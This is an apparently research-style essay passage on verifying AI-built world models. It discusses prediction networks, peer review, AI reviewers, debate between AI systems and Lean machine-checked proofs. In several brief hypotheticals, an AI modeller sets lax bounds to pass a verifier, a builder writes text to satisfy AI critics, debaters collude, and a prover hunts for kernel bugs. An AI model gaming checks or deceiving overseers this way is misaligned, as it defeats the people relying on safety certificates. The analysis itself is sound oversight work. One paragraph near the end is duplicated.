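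Someone who trains a world model makes many such choices, often without noticing. Training that minimises average squared error penalises a forecast of a storm's wind speed that is 20 miles per hour too low as much as one that is 20 too high, although the first mistake may lead to far more deaths. If an AI system builds the model, it may settle thousands of borderline cases that no person sees, and the resulting probability depends on all of those decisions.

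### Competition between models

The Gaia Network is a proposal to make prediction the basis of a world model. Its proposers want it to achieve the aims of Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in which people would use advanced AI to build a detailed simulation of the world and verify other AI systems inside it. They doubt that one central project could do this. They want a network more like the web, where anyone can publish a causal model of something they know well, such as a particular farm, and connect it to data about it. Several models of the same thing can coexist, and users choose the ones that predict best.

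Each model updates its beliefs by Bayesian inference as data arrive. The network's scores are in units of "free energy", roughly an upper limit on how surprising the data are under a model. The proposers argue that this will gradually separate good models from bad ones, because the network never deletes old contributions and users can later reduce the weight of those that turn out badly. In 2023, the company Digital Gaia built a prototype for farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The prototype used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge into probabilistic programs, and combined the projects' own reports with satellite data.

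This design is attractive for questions that are answered frequently. It tests models in actual use and rewards accuracy regardless of who built them. It would also give specialists a reason to contribute, which the central scheme does not. But it handles rare events poorly. Suppose the true chance of a regional blackout is one in 10,000 per day, or about once in 27 years. One model gives that figure, and an otherwise identical rival gives a blackout zero probability. There is a 69% chance that ten years will pass without a blackout. If they do, the rival will have the better score, by a factor of about 1.4, because it assigned no probability to an event that did not happen, and the network would not correct this error in ranking until a blackout occurred.

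The proposers say that further observations and experiments will *eventually* correct all errors of practical importance. Eventual correction may be good enough for soil quality, but not for a catastrophe that happens once. The prototype also relied partly on the projects' own reports, and its assessments were meant to guide investors who might fund those projects. This gives the people writing the reports a reason to make their results look better, and a model that accurately predicted the reports would score well even if the land was in poor condition.

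### Bounds instead of forecasts

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a verifier needs only a sound over-approximation, which bounds what can happen, rather than a forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model's predictions need not be precise or cover every property of the world. A port that wants its cranes to survive Hurricane Lee can plan for a wind speed that no hurricane will exceed, without knowing how strong Lee will become. That plan would have been safe even if the forecast was as wrong as FourCastNet's.

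This reply is strong when the bound rests on something firmer than a record of past forecasts. The share of rooftop panels that disconnect must be between 0 and 100 percent, whatever the cause. Meteorologists can estimate how strong a cyclone could become from the temperatures of the sea and the upper atmosphere, without having observed the strongest one. Such a bound can be right even if the modellers misunderstand the details, so the example of the planetary orbits is a weaker objection to it.

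Bounds that come from experience are harder to defend. Suppose engineers have never seen more than 20% of the panels disconnect at once, and they set the model's limit at 30% to be safe. Disconnections on ordinary days will stay below 30%, but they would also stay below it if the true limit were 90%, so ordinary days are not a severe test of the bound. The 3/n rule applies to breaches of a bound just as it does to failures. The engineers could allow 100%, but the verifier might then reject every plan that keeps the grid affordable. If developers reward an AI modeller for models that let useful plans through, it may also learn to set the limit at 30%, and its scores on ordinary days will not drop.

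## Peer review and organised criticism

A critic might show that a 30% limit on panel disconnections is too low, even though ordinary days won't reveal it, just by asking where the 30% came from and finding that nobody has a good answer. Scientists question one another's work in this way before publication, when journals and conferences send manuscripts to reviewers, and for years afterwards in replies, seminars and rival papers.

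In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) counted organised scepticism among four norms that govern science. Scientists suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it by logic and evidence, and their institutions require them to do so. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud to the scrutiny that fellow experts give one another's results, not to unusual honesty among scientists. He was writing decades before paper mills, and fraud no longer looks so rare. If scrutiny is the main safeguard against fraud, the character of an AI theorist matters less than Koskinen's argument about trust suggests, provided the scrutiny is good.

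### Four conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, explains why scientists need critics who think differently. Suppose the power grid's records show that transformers fail more often on hot days. An engineer who assumes that only the temperature changes on those days will conclude that heat ruins the insulation. A colleague who remembers that people use more air conditioning in hot weather may blame overloading. The same data support different theories depending on background assumptions, and people rarely notice their own assumptions.

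Longino argues that criticism can expose these assumptions if a community meets four conditions. It needs recognised forums where people can publish criticism. Its theories have to change over time in response to that criticism. Its members need some shared standards, or an objection will seem irrelevant to the people it is aimed at. Finally, they need equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. In later work Longino calls this equality "tempered", and Lee and Schunn explain that it takes account of ability and education, so a beginner doesn't have the same say as an expert on every question.

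A community in which AI systems write both the theories and the objections could easily meet Longino's first condition. The ARIA thesis already included plans for threaded discussions of each component of a world model. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, which *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes as the first conference where AI agents were the primary authors and reviewers. But Longino asks for *public* forums, so a debate among AI systems on a developer's own servers wouldn't qualify unless outsiders could read it and join in.

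Shared standards are also easy to supply, at least in principle. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the organisers of Agents4Science showed their AI reviewers sample reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. AI critics can therefore start with human standards. Longino adds that people must be able to criticise the standards too, which could be harder to arrange. If a developer trains the theorist and the critic to score well against the same written criteria, neither gains anything by pointing out that the criteria are wrong.

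Longino's condition of equality of authority concerns points of view, and a thousand reviews from copies of one model offer roughly one point of view. The condition is also meant to rule out the kind of control held by a company that trains the theorist, chooses the critics and decides which objections count. Outside critics, including human engineers who disagree with every AI reviewer on the panel, would need a right to be heard.

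Even a community that met all four conditions might agree on something false. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity ultimately amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. This objection is serious for a safety certificate, because the reviewers' agreement doesn't change how the grid behaves. Longino can reply that her account also requires theories to fit the data. But there is little data on the blackouts that matter most, so much of a certificate would still depend on agreement.

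### Criticism without uptake

AI systems have most visibly failed the condition of uptake. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

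A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' work, seeing only the finished paper and a review form, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later raised, such as hand-picked test cases and sweeping conclusions from a few failed attempts, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents treated all the complaints as about equally important and responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One grader found the result so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and kept the same basic approach after that, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

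The agents could also consult three outside AI review tools. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own views about how to answer the questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, but the agents lacked the judgement to give up on a bad idea. The AI reviewer's record doesn't prove that it has good judgement either, because both papers were poor and it might reject everything.

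This failure would be easier to spot in a world model than in a paper, because a caveat in the documentation doesn't change what the verifier calculates. If a critic objects to the 30% limit, the builder has addressed the objection only after changing the number in the model or supporting it with new evidence. Developers could track every serious objection and refuse a certificate while any remained open, but somebody would still have to decide which objections were serious.

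### How many mistakes human reviewers find

Human review is less rigorous than its reputation suggests. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied spotted a median of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

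Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, ran a larger trial with the same journal's reviewers. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. The reviewers found on average only 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

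If each reviewer finds 30% of the major errors, and their misses are independent, three reviewers together will miss about a third of the errors (0.7³). Reducing that to below 3% would take ten reviewers. Real panels probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to find.

These trials may understate what reviewers notice, since a reviewer who finds two fatal faults can recommend rejection and stop looking. But in Schroter and colleagues' trial, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials varied widely and the estimate is imprecise.

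Reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted.

Peer review before publication removes some bad work and improves some of the rest. Scientists depend on colleagues to find the remaining mistakes later, so this review can't be what makes science reliable.

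### Years to correct a mistake

Retractions give a rough idea of how long after publication problems are caught. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median time from publication to retraction was 18 months, but 31% of the papers took more than three years and 18% took more than five. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports a median of 22 months for papers on microRNA, a type of molecule that researchers study as a sign of disease. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* reports 948 days, or more than two and a half years, for papers whose retraction involved a conflict of interest.

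Average retraction times can also make correction look faster than it is. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found a mean time to retraction of 1.66 years, but mass retractions in 2023, mostly of papers published the year before, lowered that figure. Papers retracted for honest errors took 2.33 years on average, and the slowest case took nearly sixteen. All of these figures leave out false papers that nobody has retracted, and journals rarely retract a paper just because a later study fails to repeat it.

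Delays in finding false papers are usually tolerable in science, because most of these papers do little harm in the meantime. A safety certificate, however, has to be right before anyone relies on it. If a mistake in a grid controller's world model took 18 months to find, as the typical false paper in rheumatology does, the controller would make nearly 12 million decisions under a wrong certificate.

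Developers could publish a world model and wait before using it. However, if mistakes came to light at the rate they do in rheumatology, even a five-year wait would miss nearly a fifth of those eventually found. People might also find fewer mistakes during the wait than they would in the same period in science. Physicists exposed Schön because they wanted to build on his results and could not. Outsiders would have less reason to examine a world model that nobody was using.

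Some of the delay is avoidable. When journals first published a correction or warning about a microRNA paper, the retraction typically took another nine months. An operator could suspend a certificate the same day. AI critics could also examine a new component within minutes of its release, but they could help only with mistakes that show up in the equations, code or existing data.

### AI reviewers at work

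AI conferences have become the main testing ground for criticism written by AI, partly because they receive more papers than they can properly review. AAAI, one of the largest, had more than 30,000 submissions for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews cost less than $1 each and took less than a day in total. They contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

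The organisers then surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses. On average, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought that the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and more often exaggerated minor issues. About half of the responding reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper. (Answering was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.)

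Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert 783 flaws into published papers. Their system caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a language model that reviewed the paper in response to a single prompt. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on flaws in a paper's account of its significance (45%). A specialised stage of the system had caught 53% of the flaws in that last category, but the system left some of these out of the final review.

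The 64% is not directly comparable with the 30% or so for medical reviewers, because the papers and the errors were different. The test may also have favoured the machine. One language model planted the flaws and another judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the test was weighted towards flaws that language models can generate. It did not penalise false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored very well.

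For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence. On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Fewer of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86% against 92%), but its correct ones tended to matter more. Part of its lead may arise because the AI models could make at most five points per paper, while the human reviewers made about nine, including minor ones.

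The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. When each criticism from one reviewer was paired with each from another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans. Shorter reviews exaggerate this gap, because each match is a larger share of the possible pairs. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had made, and most of those were correct. An author would therefore benefit from an extra AI reviewer, but would lose a lot if three AI reviewers replaced the human panel.

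Some human reviewers have let AI write their reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detector from the company Pangram Labs had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated. This figure is uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied a different detector to about 600 of the papers and classified 5% of reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with 24% for Pangram's detector. The two detectors disagree mainly about reviews that a person drafted and a language model polished, and the results from both imply that AI had some part in more than half of all reviews.

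Baumann and colleagues also found that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without doing any more science. When a language model rewrote each paper after being given its AI review, the score rose by 0.45 points on average. AI reviewers may prefer AI-written prose, or the rewriting model may have used the review to satisfy its complaints with better wording. Either explanation is a problem for a world model whose builder and critics are AI systems. If developers train the builder on the critics' verdicts, it could learn to write documentation that satisfies the critics. The world model's equations are less vulnerable to this, because rephrasing the text around them doesn't change their predictions.

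### The case for AI critics

Despite these faults, AI critics could well improve on human review. They are cheap enough to run on every component after every revision, and they don't tire during long reviews. They also have no career reasons to hold back a rival or avoid offending a senior colleague. And they do work that people tend to skip. One AI reviewer in Kim and colleagues' study read a paper's source code, found that a calculation could fail when two of its inputs were nearly identical, and confirmed this by running an example that crashed.

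The best argument for AI critics is that people can measure and improve them. Training human reviewers has shown little benefit in trials, whereas Biswas and colleagues raised their system's detection rate from 43% to 64%, mainly by splitting the review into stages. A developer could also test critics on planted errors before choosing one.

The developer of an AI critic has commercial interests, even though the critic itself has no career. A company that wants its controller certified has reason to prefer a critic that finds fewer faults, and it can retrain the critic until it finds fewer. Independent bodies should therefore choose and test the critics, just as journals don't let authors freely pick their own reviewers. Because language models make many of the same errors, the panel should also include people and other kinds of checks.

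### When everyone hears the same result

A community of AI critics would also share results much faster than scientists do. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) used a simple model to show that faster sharing can lead a community to the wrong answer.

In one model, some scientists have to choose between two methods. They all know that the old one works half the time. The new one works with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and none of them knows which. The true probability is 0.5 + ε, so the new method is better.

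1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better.
2. Each uses the method she currently thinks better, n times.
3. She reports her results to the colleagues she is connected to.
4. Everyone updates their beliefs on the results they have seen, and the next round begins.

If the new method succeeds k times out of n, a scientist who sees this result multiplies her odds that it is better by

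((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n).

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1000, the new method should succeed about 501 times, but chance will often shift that number by 16 or more. If one trial gives 485 successes, the formula gives a factor of about 0.89. That is enough to lower someone's confidence in the new method from 52% to 49%, so she goes back to the old method.

In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between an old method and a new one that is in fact better, and they learn about the new method only by testing it. If every scientist's confidence that the new method is better falls below 50%, they all stop testing it and keep the worse method for good. When everyone hears every result, a few unlucky early trials can push the whole group below 50% at once. When each scientist hears from only two neighbours, someone further away may miss the bad results, keep testing and eventually persuade the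 others to try the new method again. Sparsely connected communities took longer but found the better method more often.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman discusses the history of research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than a thousand patients, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. If the 1954 study had been less widely known, some researchers might have kept looking for bacteria.

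Later work showed that the effect is fragile. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the model's settings and found that extra communication did harm only when the problem was hard to learn about, with few scientists, small trials and two methods of nearly equal quality. Scientists probably have more misleading results to spread when the methods are close. If the better method succeeds 50.1% of the time (ε = 0.001), it will succeed less than half the time in about 46% of trials of 1,000 attempts (n = 1000). If it succeeds 55% of the time (ε = 0.05), this happens in fewer than one trial in 1,000.

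The result implies that AI theorists can safely share everything where they can run huge numbers of computational trials. Sharing everything will remain risky where tests stay slow and small, as they will for insulation in real transformers. Copies of one model also lack the variety that Zollman's scientists start with. If every copy begins with 40% confidence in the new method, none of them will ever try it, however they communicate. Developers can fix this by ordering some copies to keep testing the unpopular option, a task that would take up years of a human scientist's career.

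Zollman's model assumes that everyone works on the same question, but AI may also affect which questions people ask. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement by scientists with one another's work. One likely reason is that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

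The study shows a correlation, and the narrowing of topics is modest. It covers decades of research in which people used AI as a tool, so it provides little evidence about AI systems that choose their own questions. But if such systems also favoured plentiful data, they would neglect the severe storms and regional blackouts that matter most to a safety case.

### Debate before a human judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, instead of asking a critic for a list of objections. Suppose one system claims that a plan for the grid is safe and the other denies it. The second questions the 30% limit on panel disconnections. The first replies that ten years of records support the limit, and the second answers that the frequency never rose far enough in those years to test it. The judge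 now has to check one fact about the records instead of reading a model with millions of components.

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. They showed that, in an idealised setting with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could correctly settle questions whose full analysis is too long to read.

Real debates favour the truth only under several conditions. The honest side must be able to find the flaw in a false argument and reduce it to a point the judge can check. The judge must not be swayed by whoever sounds better. Both debaters must also want to win, rather than collude, and they must not share a blind spot, because otherwise neither would raise the crucial objection.

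Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how the first of these conditions can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, without either side knowing where. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is wrong but can't identify the faulty step, and to the judge this looks like a weak objection to a sound argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one system breaks the claim into smaller ones and the other assigns a probability to each. They proved that an honest strategy can then win, but only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A claim that the chance of a blackout is less than one in a million might well fail that test.

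Experiments so far are encouraging for some kinds of question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker language models as judges and tested more kinds of task. Judges did better after a debate than after advice from a single AI system that might be arguing for either side. But they did clearly better than judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser.

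An auditor who can't read a whole world model is in much the same position as Khan and colleagues' judges, so debate might help her a good deal. But the answers to the judges' questions were in the story, so a debater could quote the right passage. If a world model leaves out the damp in old transformers, a debater has no passage to quote and has to know about the damp from another source. If neither debater does, the judge will hear a well-argued case for a false conclusion.

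*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues (2025), sets out what a safety argument based on debate would have to establish. One requirement is that the system's use can tolerate some errors. This rules out decisions that people can make only once, such as releasing an engineered organism, but could allow running a power grid that has a cautious backup controller.

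## Machine-checked proof and what it leaves to people

A debate can settle a question only if a human judge can check the last step. Mathematicians can now do without the judge for one kind of claim. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it accepts a correct proof whether or not anybody understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, told him it read like the work of someone on psychedelics. He was fairly sure that the proof was correct because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently nobody had understood it yet.

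If engineers could verify a whole world model by machine-checked proof, they would need much less trust, replication and criticism. How much less depends on which mistakes such a check can catch.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal checking could not give people real confidence. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, look for simpler versions and use the theorem in their own work, where a false theorem would eventually cause problems. Publication only starts this process. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

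De Millo and his co-authors were criticizing program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that software does what it should. Those proofs were long and tedious, and each applied to a single program, so nobody would want to read, simplify or reuse them. Their other objection was that somebody has to turn people's informal idea of what they want from a program into a formal specification, and no proof can cover this step because the original idea is informal.

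The paper angered advocates of formal methods. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of the field, called it a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, says it set computer science back by decades. He blames the attitude behind it for today's insecure software, and expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit any remaining vulnerabilities.

It is hard to say how much delay one paper caused, since proving software correct was also slow and expensive. But later tests of verified software support Omohundro on the value of proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random programs to test compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without warning.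 The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved its core correct, and the tests found no such error in that core after six years of processor time.

The same tests support the point De Millo and his co-authors made about the informal step. CompCert's developers had described the PowerPC processor in formal terms but left out a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. The compiler therefore produced some instructions with numbers too large for the real processor, and the proof didn't rule these out because it relied on the incomplete description. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating networks of computers. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about the surrounding software, from the specifications and from the verification tools, and none was in the verified protocols.

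### How a small program can check a vast proof

In Lean, every statement is a "type", which determines what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the function does this. Anyone who has a proof of A can then apply the function to it to get a proof of B that the kernel will accept.

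Each of these checks is local. The kernel examines only one step and the statements it cites, regardless of what the whole proof is for. A proof with 40 million lines takes longer to check than one with 40, but its individual steps need not be any harder to check, which is why the checker can be so short.

The method used to find the proof also makes no difference. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, even if an AI system finds a proof by guesswork or is trying to deceive its users, the kernel will accept the proof only if every step follows. The system's honesty and track record don't matter here, so Koskinen's worry about depending on something that cannot be trusted does not arise.

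People still have to trust the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes, which is a reason for some caution. An honest mathematician's error would have to coincide with a kernel bug to get through, which is very unlikely. An AI system that developers reward for every accepted proof might learn to look for such bugs, so the extra kernels matter more for its proofs. Hardware can also fail, but running the check on a second computer removes most of that risk.

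The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Lean's standard library relies on three, and users can add their own. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wanted to state theorems in Lean without proving them, so he added an axiom that makes every statement provable. This was sensible for his purpose, but anyone could use the same axiom to "prove" that 1 = 2. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can spot such an axiom in seconds.

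Definitions take more work. Van Doorn's formal statement of the classification theorem for finite simple groups is only a few lines long. It puts each of these groups into one of a few families, but somebody has to define every family, including 26 exceptional groups that fit none of the general patterns. He gave explicit equations for most of the 26. A wrong symbol in one of them could define a different group, and the kernel cannot check whether a definition matches the group he intended.

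### Two proofs that defeated their readers

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it, and the editor told Hales that they had run out of energy. The journal published the text in 2005.

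Hales had by then decided to have proof assistants check everything. He and 21 colleagues finished in August 2014, more than a decade after he started. They used one proof assistant to check a long list of special cases and another to prove the main theorem, which took the result of that check as an assumption. A person who relies on the theorem therefore still has to check that the result and the assumption are the same statement, though this is a small task compared with the one that exhausted the referees.

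The classification of finite simple groups was a much larger problem. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic parts of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part on "quasithin" groups depended on a manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had never finished. Mathematicians used the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages.

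Axiom, a start-up, announced in October 2026 that its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents to formalise the classification, or translate it into a language that a proof assistant can check. The agents took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. They also found a fault in a published argument for one of the main supporting theorems, and had to take another route. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces the fault to a 1986 paper by John Walter, in which a key claim fails for the group PSL₂(49). The repair needed a new theorem, which Axiom developed with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

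Reports differ on how many other mistakes there were. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable, while Huxiu mentions 34 major discrepancies. Either way, the experts were right about the theorem even though parts of the proof were wrong. De Millo and his co-authors could fairly point out that people had used the classification for decades without finding a contradiction. But Walter's mistake survived forty years of reading and use, so their social process is a slow way to find a false step.

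### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026 in a release of 722 manuscripts, mostly by an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems.

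They did. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports, repairing proofs and correcting claims. (OpenAI says that it found the problems in an internal audit; some later reports credit outside experts.)

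Mathematicians have confirmed results more slowly than OpenAI published them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share of main results with Lean proofs had risen to about 42% by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the collection to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs that Lean had not checked would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

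Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. This would help in judging the unformalised manuscripts, just as it helps to know how many candidate models an AI system tried before one passed a test. It doesn't matter for the Lean proofs, because a valid proof is still valid if it came after 3,999 failures.

Lean proofs have also changed what human reviewers do. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that it was hard to tell what OpenAI was claiming, since "existence" could mean existence throughout space or only in a small volume. Five physicists then examined the result, leaving the deductions to Lean and concentrating on what the statement meant. Mint's *AI has proved that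 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how they checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the official problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a grid controller always keeps supply at or above demand. She measures both in whole megawatts and writes the requirement in Lean as

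supply − demand ≥ 0.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a controller always keeps a power grid's supply at or above demand. She writes this in Lean as "supply − demand ≥ 0", an AI system returns a one-line proof, and Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts it. But she has used Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which have no negatives, and Lean defines 900 − 1,000 on them as 0. The statement is therefore true for any controller, including one that leaves the grid 100 megawatts short. If she had written "demand ≤ supply", the proof would have failed for such a controller.

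A valid proof can also be useless because its assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so engineers could use a power grid model that contains one to prove that there will never be a blackout. They can guard against this by finding one situation that meets all the assumptions, such as an ordinary day in the grid's records.

Mismatches also occur in major results. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, as both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ. One lemma (a supporting result) concerns an equation in which F is a known function and φ is the unknown. According to the paper, bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives are enough to bound φ and its first m derivatives.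 The closest theorems in the Lean code require bounds on m + 5 derivatives of F.

Both numbers come from splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation can enlarge that wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by |k|^m. Its contribution is then at most about

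|k| × |k|^m × |k|^−(m+4) = |k|^−3.

The problem here is two-dimensional, so these contributions have a finite sum and four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate, in which the contributions shrink like |k|^−4, and therefore requires a fifth derivative. As a result, Lean accepted a valid proof of a weaker lemma than the one in the paper.

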